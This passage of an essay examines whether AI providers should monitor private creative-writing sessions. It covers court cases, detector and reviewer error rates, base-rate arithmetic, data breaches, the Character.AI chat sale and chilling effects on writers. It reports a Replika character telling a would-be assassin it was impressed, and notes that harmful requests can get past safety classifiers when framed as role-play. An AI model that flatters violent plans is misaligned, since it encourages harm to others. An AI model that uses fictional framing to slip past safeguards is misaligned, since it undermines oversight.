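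The majority had an innocent explanation for most of this. Valle often saw Sauer when he was in Maryland, and he brought his wife and baby to the lunch. The blueprint gave a false surname and date of birth for Sauer, and when Bolinger asked for her address, Valle pretended not to know it. Straub replied that Valle might have been hiding details from a partner he didn't yet trust, and that choosing between these explanations was up to the jury.

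The majority's reading is more convincing on criminal guilt, but the evidence about Sauer was troubling enough to justify an investigation. Although the courts cleared the defendant of conspiracy, two of the correspondents who shared his fantasies online turned out to be dangerous in other cases. In 2014, an English court convicted Bolinger of trying to meet a girl under 16 after grooming her, and a New York jury convicted Michael VanHise of taking part in a separate kidnapping conspiracy.

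The evidence that separated fantasy from planning was mostly outside the chats. Investigators could check whether Valle owned a remote cabin, had bought any of the equipment or regularly met Sauer for lunch. A provider's reviewer usually can't check such things. In this case, a reviewer would have seen real names, photographs, dates and a written plan, which would have been good grounds for a referral, but Valle spent 20 months in detention before the judge overturned the verdict.

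### A poem and a rap song

In a criminal threats case, the court decides a narrower question than whether a writer is dangerous. In March 2001, a 15-year-old at a California high school gave a classmate a poem labelled "Dark Poetry", with a note saying that his poems described him and his feelings. The poem's narrator says he can be "the next kid to bring guns to kill students at school". Eleven days earlier, a student had shot two others dead at another California school. The classmate fled the campus in fear, and police found a handgun and a rifle belonging to the boy's uncle in the house where the boy was living. A juvenile court found that he had made criminal threats against two students and ordered 100 days in juvenile hall.

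The Supreme Court of California reversed that finding in *In re George T* (2004). Under California law, a threat has to be so unequivocal, unconditional, immediate and specific that it conveys a serious purpose and an immediate prospect of being carried out. The poem said the narrator "can" kill, and the juvenile court had read this as "will". The circumstances didn't resolve the ambiguity, because the boy had no history of conflict with the two girls, made no threatening gestures and did nothing to suggest he was about to act.

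The court refused to presume that poems aren't threats, since someone can put a plain death threat into rhyme. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania reached the opposite result in *Commonwealth v. Knox* (2018), which concerned a rap song that appeared on YouTube. It upheld Jamal Knox's conviction, holding that the song was a true threat. The results differed because the song named two police officers who were due to testify against its performers and referred to when the officers' shifts ended, and because the officers could hear it.

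Even so, the California judges thought the school had been right to act on the poem. Justice Marvin Baxter wrote separately that the authorities would have been "remiss" if they hadn't responded. The authorities knew that a student was frightened, that the boy had chosen to show her the poem, and that there had recently been a school shooting elsewhere in the state. In a private session, the user hasn't shown the text to another person, so a provider that wants to intervene has to rely on any evidence of a plan in the text and the user's other messages.

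## Can detectors and reviewers tell fiction from intent?

A provider that searches private sessions for evidence of planned violence needs software to flag a few sessions and, usually, people to review them. Both make mistakes, and because very few writers are planning violence, even a small error rate can produce more wrong referrals than right ones.

### Word lists, classifiers and written policies

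The oldest detectors compare text with a list of words and flag any match, which is probably why AI Dungeon's filter flagged a mention of an eight-year-old laptop. Word lists are cheap, and some companies still depend on them. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a report by Australia's online safety regulator, describes four services as they were in mid-2025. Chub AI relied solely on a list of words and phrases to catch prompts for new child abuse material. Character.AI used a list of terms to decide when to direct users to help with suicide or self-harm, although such a list can't distinguish a character's despair from the user's.

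Trained classifiers came next. Developers show a program thousands of texts that people have labelled acceptable or forbidden, and the program learns which features go with each label. It can recognise a threat that contains no listed word, but it also learns the labellers' habits. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) trained classifiers on moderation decisions from Reddit communities and tested them on 50 artificial sentences that mentioned moderators without criticising them. Sixteen of the 60 classifiers flagged every sentence. The artificial wording may partly explain this, but real comments containing the word "mod" also had high removal rates. A classifier trained on the decisions of reviewers who disliked dark fiction could likewise treat the subject itself as a violation.

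Modern filters can rely heavily on individual words. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the hate speech filter on the streaming site Twitch, found few false positives overall. Most of them came from one dataset, and nearly 73% of those contained profanity, which is also common in crime novels.

The newest detectors are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The provider gives the model the text to check and a set of rules in ordinary language. *LPG* (2026) describes a model that works out the intent behind the text, picks out the relevant rules, checks the text against them, and then gives a verdict that names any rule the text breaks. In principle, a provider could instruct such a model to allow fictional murders and flag plans against real people, without first collecting thousands of labelled examples. Anthropic's classifiers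 are Claude models, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), and the company can run several at once, each looking for a different kind of harm. But if ten independent classifiers each wrongly flagged one harmless writing session in a thousand, together they would wrongly flag almost one in a hundred.

Because reasoning takes time and computing power, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select which content its Safety Reasoner, an internal reasoning model, will assess. A story they don't flag may never get this more careful assessment. A harmless thriller full of alarming words may well get it, but that affects the writer little as long as only software reviews the text.

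### Published error rates

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports tests of models that use a written policy to judge text. In one test, the company gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model judged the text correctly under all of them. The Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the larger of the two openly available models, scored 46.3%. This scoring is harsh because one mistake counts as much as several.

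On two simpler tests, these models had F1 scores of about 79% to 83%. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of forbidden texts that the detector finds. If both are 80%, one flag in five is wrong and the detector misses one forbidden text in five. OpenAI observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform a model that reasons directly from the policy.

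Those results date from October 2025, and newer models are probably better. But *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (September 2026) tested whether models could apply one specific criterion, and found that they still didn't always follow it. Sometimes they applied a broader standard of what is unsafe, and blocked requests that mentioned a harmful procedure even though the criterion didn't call for it. They also missed some text that a criterion did forbid, despite finding most of the threats in standard benchmarks. A provider could therefore write a careful exemption for murder mysteries and still have a detector that flags them.

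*GLiGuard* (2026) examined errors on five benchmarks and found that many were disputes about the right label. Among the real errors, false positives came mainly from alarming words in harmless contexts, while false negatives came mainly from harmful requests disguised as role-play or elaborate fiction. Providers therefore can't exempt everything with a fictional frame.

Error rates for fiction in particular are scarce, even from companies whose main product is role-play. eSafety asked the four companion services for the error rate of each tool they used, and none gave a number. Chub AI had no figures. Nomi had stopped recording error rates for some tools and didn't know them for others. Chai rated its tools' error rates only as high, medium or low. Character.AI said its methods, which included measuring precision and recall, did not translate into an error rate.

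Recognising fiction is easier than judging the writer's intent. The model that Gupta and colleagues used to label ChatGPT conversations was right 97% of the time when it identified a request for fiction. A search for the words "story", "dialogue", "script" and "scene" returned 35% of the conversations, close to the 34% that the model labelled as fiction, though the search presumably also caught programmers asking for scripts. Either method would have classed Jesse Van Rootselaar's stories about shootings as fiction, but a provider deciding on a referral needs information about the writer that this label doesn't give.

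### Why stories are hard to judge

First-person narration is hard to classify even when it isn't fiction. One of the benchmarks in *GLiGuard* included people's accounts of accidents, sports injuries and past self-harm. The benchmark labeled some of them unsafe, but the model classified them as safe, and the researchers thought its answer was defensible because there is no clear consensus on such texts. A novel in diary form is even harder to classify because its author is trying to make it sound real.

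Chai told eSafety that it avoids sentiment analysis, which scores text as positive, negative or neutral, because it considers the method "technically inappropriate" for fiction. This is sensible, since a harmless tragedy can be negative throughout and a person can describe a real plan for murder in positive language. Chai instead uses a classifier to look for the user's goal in the conversation, which is closer to what a provider needs to know. But a person who wants a frightening scene and a person who wants to rehearse an attack can type the same request.

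A detector also needs both sides of a session, with each line marked as the user's or the model's. AI Dungeon's first system banned some players for text the model had written. In the Brazilian case that Rijo described, the lawyer says investigators received only the user's side.

Detectors need to track context over long periods because both a thriller and a real plan can build towards violence over weeks. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that new training and safety summaries improved the model's safe responses in simulated cases of harm to others, by 16% within long conversations and by 52% across separate ones. These tests show that ChatGPT has become better at noticing danger that emerges slowly, but they don't measure how often it wrongly suspects a novelist. OpenAI also checked everyday chats and found no meaningful user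 preference between replies with and without the summaries, but few everyday chats resemble a revenge story written over three weeks.

A detector may also work much better in some languages than in others. OpenAI tested its policy-reading models on general questions in 14 languages. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 85.3% in Spanish, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba. The test didn't involve moderation, but a model that makes more errors in Yoruba will presumably misjudge more Yoruba stories. Slang causes similar mistakes within a language. eSafety notes that some sentiment-analysis tools handle coded language poorly, and gang members' dialogue in a crime novel may consist mostly of such language.

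### A base-rate example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 10 million people write violent fiction with a model and ten of them are planning an attack. A detector flags 90% of those ten and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Reviewers read every flagged session and report 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones to the police.

| Stage | Planning an attack | Not planning one | Share planning one |
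|---|---|---|---|
| All writers | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1 in 1 million |
| Flagged by the detector | 9 | About 100,000 | About 1 in 11,000 |
| Referred by reviewers | About 8 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 125 |

The detector and the reviewers each clear 99% of the harmless writers they look at, yet more than 99% of the referrals are wrong because harmless writers outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one before screening. OpenAI made the same general point about rare mental health emergencies in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It compared its detectors to tests for a rare disease, which may flag more healthy people than sick ones, and wrote that "we have to tolerate some false positives."

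For most referrals to be right, the reviewers would have to be far more accurate. They pass on 90% of the nine true flags, or 8.1 on average, so they could pass on at most eight of the 100,000 false ones, about 1 in 12,000. Even if they wrongly passed on only 1 in 1,000, a tenth of the error rate in the example, they would still refer about 100 harmless writers alongside the eight dangerous ones.

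Reviewing 100,000 flagged sessions at ten minutes each would take nearly 17,000 hours. Character.AI told eSafety that it had 16 moderators in September 2025, including contractors. A team of that size would need about six months of full-time work to review them all. Ten minutes also isn't long enough to read three weeks of drafts. Chai reported 6.5 trust and safety staff, including engineers who spent only part of their time on that work. Chub AI and Nomi had nobody dedicated to it.

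### How far the example holds

The example treats the reviewers' judgment as a single yes or no, but reviewers can look for specific evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they refer only users who mention both a real target and a step taken outside the chat. If half of the eight dangerous users mention both, but only one in 1,000 of the harmless users does, the reviewers refer about four dangerous people and one harmless writer. Four in five referrals are then correct, but the reviewers miss half of the dangerous people they would otherwise have referred.

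Harmless sessions that are still flagged after two rounds of checks will tend to be the most realistic ones, so they are more likely than average to contain real streets and names. Gilberto Valle's chats had real names, photographs and dates. Repeated flags can also mislead. Twenty flags on the same murderous narrator are little better evidence of intent than one, because they all come from the same plot. Reviewers have much better grounds for concern when a user keeps returning to the same real person in unrelated conversations, outside any story.

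The result also depends heavily on how rare the danger is. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1,500 times the share of attackers in the example. Among 10 million users, that would be 15,000 people. The same hypothetical detector would flag 13,500 of them and about 100,000 others, so roughly one flag in eight would be correct before review, and more than nine in ten would be correct after it. The system could therefore be quite good at deciding whom to offer a helpline, even though it is hopeless at finding attackers. However, OpenAI's estimate is uncertain, and not everyone who shows such signs is in immediate danger.

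OpenAI made about 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Even if all of them had come from a group of 10 million fiction writers, that would be only about a fifth of the example's total. OpenAI must therefore flag fewer harmless sessions than the example's detector, dismiss more of those it flags, or both, though most of its referrals could still be wrong.

Police visits don't reliably stop attacks, which weakens the argument that most referrals don't need to be right. If a calm visit did reliably stop an attack, 1,000 unnecessary visits might be justified to stop eight attacks. But officers had been to Van Rootselaar's home several times before she killed anyone. A visit can also end in an arrest, or go badly wrong if the person is in crisis.

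Many more mistakes are acceptable when the response is milder. If the model asked all 100,000 flagged writers whether any of this was real, nearly all of them would lose only a minute. A ban does more harm, particularly if the writer loses access to a manuscript, but usually less than a police visit. Milder measures also protect people less. Van Rootselaar, for example, opened a second account. Odds of 1 in 11,000 justify a question from the model, and odds of 1 in 125 might justify a closer look at the account, but neither justifies sending the police to someone's home.

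### Do reviewers agree with each other?

If two trained reviewers reach opposite conclusions about the same session, at least one of them is wrong. How often reviewers agree is therefore a rough check on how accurate they could be.

OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate more than 1,800 ChatGPT replies in serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. That may not be far above chance, since two raters who each approved 80% of replies at random would agree 68% of the time. The figures are only indirect evidence about referrals, because the clinicians judged the model's replies rather than the danger posed by users. Still, even experts who could read the whole reply often disagreed, and the base-rate example requires reviewers who almost never make a mistake.

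People agree more easily about what a text is than about whether it is acceptable. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, the labellers' agreement score was 0.90 on whether a conversation asked for fiction, and about 0.80 for fan fiction and explicit content, which the researchers considered harder and more subjective.

Professionals have disagreed in the few well-documented decisions about real danger. Some OpenAI employees disagreed with their managers about Van Rootselaar, and two of the three appeals judges rejected the FBI's sorting of Valle's chats. Disputed cases attract attention, so reviewers probably disagree less often than these examples suggest. OpenAI's published accounts of its referral process don't give an agreement rate for its reviewers. It could easily measure one by having two reviewers assess the same sessions separately.

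Companies usually get moderators to agree with one another by leaving them little to decide. *CoPE* (2025) explains that policy teams try to write "black and white codes" for front-line reviewers, with instructions on when to pass a difficult case upwards. These codes work reasonably well for nudity, because a reviewer can check a picture against a list, but less well for danger, where the most useful detail may be one that nobody thought to put in the rules.

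OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* described a small team that could refer cases involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. The criteria OpenAI described in April 2026 are more flexible and leave more to each reviewer's judgment. The change is understandable after Tumbler Ridge, but a writer's chance of being referred may now depend more on which reviewer handles the case.

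### Appeals and reversals

Appeals show some of the mistakes that reviewers and software make. According to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), the company reversed 1,500 bans after 36,000 appeals in the second half of 2024, or about 4%. In the first half of 2026, the share was about 11%. Bans rose from 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 to 1.45 million a year later and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. Faster enforcement may have caught more innocent people, but a more lenient appeals team or a different mix of bans could also explain the higher reversal rate.

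Social networks often reverse moderation decisions when users appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports reversals in 30% of 165 million appeals since the EU's law on online platforms took effect. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, approved 42% of users' appeals in the EU in the second half of 2025. Neither figure is an error rate for all decisions, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case.

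A platform's reported accuracy can differ widely from the results of independent appeals. TikTok (2025) reported that its moderation was 99.2% accurate in the first half of 2025, when it removed about 27.8 million items. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that the centre, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, overturned 41 of the 83 TikTok removals it examined. Both figures can be true because only a tiny and unusual share of removals reaches the centre. If the remaining 0.8% of TikTok's removals were mistakes, it would have wrongly removed more than 200,000 items in six months.

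The centre's results also help measure how often reviewers agree, because its staff apply the platform's own rules to the same content. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the disputes where it could see the content. For violence and crime, it overturned 12 of 20 removals and disagreed with 75% of decisions to leave content up. Reviewers therefore make mistakes in both directions, and stricter enforcement would correct some of them but cause more wrongful removals. The centre also overturned 35% of the account suspensions it could review, but it could review fewer than 150 because the platforms usually failed to supply the content.

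All of these disputes concerned public posts, which a user can show to an outside body without giving up much privacy. A novelist who appeals a ban over a private story may have to show the story to more strangers to prove it is harmless.

OpenAI lets users appeal bans, but its description of the process doesn't mention any way to appeal a referral to the police. The writer may not learn of a referral until the police arrive, and by then an appeal to the company couldn't undo it. OpenAI may not discover that it was wrong unless the police report back on what they found.

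## What human review and stored logs cost writers

When software wrongly flags a story, a stranger may read it without the writer finding out. Strangers also read unflagged stories, because providers check the quality of replies, lose data to hackers, go bankrupt and receive court orders.

### Project Lily

In September 2026, Cox revealed that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the model's replies, work called Project Lily inside the company. Part of their job is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and stop it from presenting itself as human. The contractors sometimes see whole conversations, but not usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Someone who works with the prompts doubted that users "would imagine some contractor somewhere" analysing their chats.

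According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), the contractors can also see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, and this sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. OpenAI removes personal details with a model called Privacy Filter, but warns on the model's page that it can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. Fiction is probably difficult for such a filter because it has to distinguish the names of characters from those of the writer's family, and a thinly disguised account of a divorce may be recognisable without any names.

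Project Lily's contractors judge ChatGPT's replies rather than its users, so their work isn't safety review. But someone who typed a sexual fantasy believing only a program would see it is embarrassed that a stranger read it, and the stranger's job makes little difference. The user also can't tell which kind of reviewer, if any, opened the chat.

A survey experiment supports this. Tran, Lu and colleagues, in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 American ChatGPT users to judge 30 scenarios each, in which someone else received their conversations. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company, or whether the purpose was to improve the product, personalise adverts or fight terrorism. People found the sharing more acceptable if they had consented, or if the chats were anonymous or had identifying details removed. The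 scenarios were hypothetical and didn't mention fiction, but the results suggest that OpenAI would reassure users little by explaining that its contractors only want to improve the model, and more by asking permission first.

### Developers who can read everything

The developer of a small companion site may be able to read any user's chats. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism watched Noé Campo, who runs Seewa AI from his flat in Paris, read a user's intimate exchange with a character. The site falsely told users that their conversations were encrypted and stayed between them and their companion. "It's scary how much people trust websites," Campo said. Seewa AI's nearly 400 users had also uploaded photos, about a third of which were tagged as intimate.

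Campo also used the chats to bring back users who had been away for several days. His system emailed them a message related to their last conversation, such as a question about an annoying boss. Minh Luong, who built a larger site called OpenCharacter, said he had seen many of his users' chats, most of them romantic or sexual role-play. He later sold the site to a buyer he didn't name.

The Bureau spoke to only four developers, so its article can't show how many small sites work this way. But it does show that a site with few filters may offer less privacy than a strict one.

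### Leaked prompts and role-play

The 2021 contractor leak put around 100 excerpts from AI Dungeon stories online. Later leaks have been thousands of times larger.

In September 2024, a hacker broke into Muah.ai, a site offering "uncensored" AI partners. *Muah.AI Data Breach*, from the breach-notification service Have I Been Pwned, reports that the breach exposed 1.9 million email addresses and prompts for generating images. 404 Media's *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the stolen database contained users' interactions with their chatbots. Many of the prompts described the sexual exploitation of children, so some of the people exposed had asked for things that any provider should refuse.

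The thief also took the fantasies of people who had asked for nothing of the kind. By October, there were reports of extortion attempts, according to Malwarebytes' *AI girlfriend site breached, user fantasies stolen* (2024). It was unclear whether the extortionists had read what each victim wrote or only used the email addresses. An address might be enough, since someone listed in such a database will struggle to convince a spouse that their prompts were harmless.

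Similar services have exposed data since then:

| Service | Date | What was exposed | What could identify users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chattee Chat, a companion app | 2025 | Over 43 million messages and 600,000 images and videos | IP addresses and device identifiers |
| KomikoAI, a comic generator | February 2026 | Posts and prompts from about 1.06 million accounts | Names and email addresses |
| MyLovely.AI, a companion site | April 2026 | 113,000 explicit prompts | User IDs on nearly 70,000 of them |
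| 302.ai, an AI platform | October 2026 | Over 144,000 chat logs among 17.6 million files | Personal details in the chats |

These incidents varied in severity. Researchers found Chattee Chat's messages on a server with no access restrictions, according to BetaNews' *AI girlfriend apps leaked millions of intimate conversations and images*. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports that nobody had confirmed malicious access to 302.ai's files. The MyLovely.AI data appeared on a dark web forum, and Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* advised users to expect sexual extortion. Writers who don't use erotica sites are also at risk. The data stolen from KomikoAI lets anyone match a prompt for a comic to its author's email address, according to *KomikoAI Breach* (2026).

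These leaks came from storing chats insecurely, and safety monitoring doesn't appear to have caused any of them. But monitoring gives providers a reason to store chats for longer, especially flagged ones. If a provider keeps flagged stories for two years and deletes the rest sooner, whoever breaks in will find a collection of its users' most embarrassing writing, including stories flagged by mistake.

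### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for auction, including its users' chat histories. An earlier version of the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to *Private chats could be part of this AI company’s bankruptcy sale* (Bradbury, 2026). *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that forty-two attorneys general objected, saying the company had promised users that it would never sell their data. Some of the platform's characters had also made promises to users, including one that it would share nothing "without your explicit permission", according to a US Justice Department filing that Bradbury quotes.

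On December 2, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won with a bid worth more than $32 million. The buyer was formed one day before Character.AI selected its first offer, of $10 million. If the court approves the sale, the buyer will receive adults' chat histories. Character.AI says it has excluded the accounts and data of users under 18. Adults who hear about the sale in time can delete their accounts before the transfer.

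The data on offer also included the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), which relays a press release from California's attorney general. Bradbury likewise lists internal risk scores in the earlier proposal. A score that only decided whether someone saw a helpline number was fairly harmless while it stayed inside the company, but a new owner could read it as a judgment on the person. If the score came from a death scene in a romance, the writer would have no obvious way to correct it.

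A reasonable argument for transferring the chats is that deleting them would take away characters many users were attached to, as happened to users of Replika and users in China. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) explains that Character.AI built its product on role-play that continues for weeks or months. A buyer could address both this loss and the privacy concern by asking each adult whether to transfer their chats and deleting those of anyone who didn't reply. Some people would lose a story because they overlooked the request, but they wouldn't discover later that a company they had never heard of owned it.

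### Copyright lawyers and prosecutors

Courts can make a provider keep or hand over chats against its wishes. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in the copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats. The general duty to keep newly deleted chats ended that September. The newspaper then demanded 20 million conversations, a demand OpenAI attacked in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). In January 2026, a district judge upheld an order to produce the conversations with identifying details removed.

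OpenAI had its own reasons to resist, because the chats might show ChatGPT reproducing the newspaper's articles. Its users had no part in the dispute. If only 1% of the conversations contained fiction, the order would have given the newspaper's lawyers and experts access to 200,000 stories. Restricting who could see the material and removing names made the exposure much less serious than a leak. Sam Altman had already warned of this risk in July 2025, when he said that if a user tells ChatGPT their "most sensitive stuff" and a lawsuit follows, the company could have to produce it. He called this "very screwed up" (quoted in Smith (2025), *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT*).

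Prosecutors have also used creative prompts as evidence. In October 2025, federal prosecutors charged Jonathan Rinderknecht with starting a fire in Los Angeles on New Year's Day that later became the Palisades fire, which killed 12 people. They cited evidence about his movements that night and a picture of a burning forest and a fleeing crowd that he had asked ChatGPT to make months earlier. He pleaded not guilty. The picture is weak evidence of arson, just as a violent essay is weak evidence of a planned school attack.

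Role-play was a larger part of the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages, many of them sexual, with a Replika character he called Sarai. Prosecutors told the court that he had described himself to the character as an assassin and that it had replied that it was impressed. Chail pleaded guilty, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years. The chats helped to explain his state of mind after police had caught him with the crossbow, but without that evidence, his claim to be an assassin could have been part of a spy story.

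A stored story can end up in court if its author is accused of a crime years later, though few writers are ever prosecuted. Divorce and custody disputes are a more common risk, since a lawyer may try to use a parent's violent or sexual role-play to argue that the parent is unfit.

### What the work does to reviewers

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), by Billy Perrigo of Time, is the best-documented account of people reading abusive text for an AI company. From late 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing company whose workers in Kenya labelled them so that OpenAI could train a filter. Some passages described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in detail. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour.

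All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions after reading a passage about sexual abuse. Three said Sama expected them to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, though the company put the figure at 70. Sama offered counselling, which the workers described as rare and unhelpful. The company ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. The following year, Kenyan workers petitioned their parliament to investigate conditions in the industry.

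Four interviews can't show how common such harm is. The evidence on content moderators in general is stronger. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators to settle claims that the work had damaged their mental health. But those moderators saw photographs and videos of real violence as well as text. A reviewer of private fiction mostly reads about invented victims, which is presumably easier to bear, though the reviewer often can't be sure the victims are invented.

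Small developers do some of this work themselves. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app from Romania, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that he and his wife review flagged content and "have to read all kinds of crazy stuff". Luong found much of what he read on OpenCharacter disturbing. Neither man has the training or support that a large company could provide.

The Kenyan workers were labelling examples for a filter, so restricting the model can also require people to read horrible text. But a company can train a filter on a limited collection, and models can now do more of the labelling. People who review flagged sessions have to read new material for as long as the service runs. With each false positive, they read another graphic scene without protecting anybody.

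### What writers said about government surveillance

The best evidence that people write less freely when someone may be watching predates chatbots. In 2013, months after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American government surveillance, PEN American Center, a writers' organisation, surveyed more than 500 American writers for *Chilling Effects*. Sixteen percent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a particular topic because of surveillance, and another 11% had seriously considered it. A second PEN survey, *Global Chilling* (2015), covered 772 writers in 50 countries. In countries classed as free, 34% said they had avoided a topic or seriously considered doing so.

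PEN campaigned against the surveillance, and writers who were worried about it had more reason to answer PEN's surveys. The surveys also relied on writers' own accounts, which may be inaccurate and are hard to check. For example, a writer who abandoned a novel because the idea was weak might prefer to blame government surveillance.

In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), Jonathon Penney compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism before and after the Snowden revelations of June 2013. Views fell by a fifth or more, and a rising trend became a falling one. Less sensitive articles did not show the same change, so a general decline in Wikipedia's traffic is an unlikely explanation. Interest in terrorism could have fallen for other reasons at about the same time, but the study is good evidence that lawful readers avoided subjects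 they thought might look suspicious.

These studies concern governments, which can put people in prison. A provider usually can't do worse than close an account, unless it refers the user to the police. But the surveillance that Snowden revealed was remote from most people's lives, while a provider's reviewer may read the scene a user wrote last night. It isn't obvious which would inhibit a writer more.

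### What chatbot users say and do

In surveys, many chatbot users express unease about privacy. In the study by Tran and colleagues, 82% of participants rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and participants on average doubted that theirs would stay private. Yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. A DuckDuckGo survey found that 58% of respondents were uncomfortable with companies training models on their chats, according to CyberInsider. DuckDuckGo markets itself as a private alternative, so it benefits from such results. Reported discomfort also doesn't show that people changed their behaviour.

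Most participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) reported doing nothing to protect their privacy during conversations in which the chatbot seemed empathetic, and almost all said they shared more when they felt that empathy. Some took precautions, which often limited how they could use the chatbot. American women in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) feared surveillance and even criminal charges when they asked about sexual and reproductive health. Their fear is easy to understand where abortion is illegal, but the finding may not apply to people who write fiction.

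In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) observed ten computer science students using a copy of ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting emails and summarising documents. The researchers had planted personal details in the material and didn't tell the students that the study was about privacy. In the first session, the students concentrated on the tasks and showed little concern about privacy. In the second, whenever they tried to send certain details, a panel appeared with options to remove, fake or generalise them. The students then protected more information, sometimes by hand.

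Only ten students took part, and the panel always came in the second session, so practice may explain part of the change. But the result fits the surveys well. People may share freely because nothing on the screen reminds them that anyone could read the chat, and become careful once they are reminded. CyberInsider reports that only 25% of DuckDuckGo's respondents knew that courts or police might be able to obtain chatbot records.

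Some precautions don't make writing worse. A novelist who changes a friend's real name before pasting in a chapter protects the friend and loses almost nothing. A chilling effect begins when the writer cuts the scene about the friend or avoids the app because of monitoring.

### Being refused and being read

The most relevant study of creative users, *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025), is about moderation. Gao, Chen and colleagues at the University of Chicago analysed 130 Reddit posts and 3,839 comments about moderation during creative tasks, such as writing fiction and making art. The posts covered six products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Midjourney. Users often complained that filters treated horror and fantasy as harmful and romance as sexual. Some said the explanations they received were useless, and one had waited five months for OpenAI to restore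 an account.

The study's clearest account of a chilling effect comes from a former user of ChatGPT's image generator. After too many unjustified warnings, this person would think of ideas but not try them, "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings", and eventually stopped using the tool. Lan Gao, who led the study, told the UChicago Data Science Institute that opaque moderation had hampered users' creativity and could shift their expression away from its original purpose.

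The researchers searched for posts about moderation, so their sample can't show how many creative users give up. It also contains only what people said on Reddit, so it can't show what they stopped making. The former user feared warnings and perhaps a ban, but nothing in the comment suggests a fear that an employee was looking at the pictures.

A refusal interrupts one scene, but a writer who fears being read may avoid the subject altogether, including scenes the model would have written. If filters cause most of the harm, ending human review won't help much, and providers should concentrate on better filters and clearer explanations. But a provider whose users mainly fear readers could keep a strict filter and still make them feel much freer by promising that nobody will read their sessions.

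Existing cases don't clearly separate the effects of filters from those of human review. Replika's users suffered from a filter alone, so refusals can hurt even when nobody reads the text. AI Dungeon's players got a filter and human review together, and Latitude later eased both in the same month, so even its own usage figures might not have shown which change mattered to players. The best evidence that being read harms writers in itself is that many players objected specifically to employees reading their stories, but this is again evidence of what people said.

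### ChatGPT kept growing

Defenders of monitoring can reply that people don't seem to mind. Tran and colleagues cite 400 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2025. By that November, OpenAI reported 800 million, even though the public had learned that a court had made the company keep deleted chats and that it referred some users to the police. Cox put the number at more than 900 million in September 2026.

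This is good evidence that disclosures don't drive away most users, but much weaker evidence about writers of dark or intimate fiction. Suppose that 1% of 800 million users write such stories and that half of them leave after a disclosure. ChatGPT would lose 4 million users, or 0.5% of the total, and its growth would hide the loss. A writer who dropped only the risky stories and kept using ChatGPT for emails would not affect the count. Penney found his effect in 48 particular Wikipedia articles and might have missed it in the site's total traffic.

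Many users also hadn't heard the news, and some who had may have felt they had no good alternative. The people in Tran's survey who discussed their health while doubting that the chat would stay private presumably got something they valued, but the exposure may still have harmed them.

OpenAI could test the effect on writers better than anyone outside the company. Using aggregate analysis like Anthropic's Clio, it could measure how common erotica, violence and stories about suicide were in chats, relative to harmless fantasy, in the weeks before and after Cox's article. A fall would not by itself show that writers had abandoned those subjects, because some might have continued the same stories on NovelAI or with a model on their own computers.

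## Legal and ethical tests for a monitoring regime

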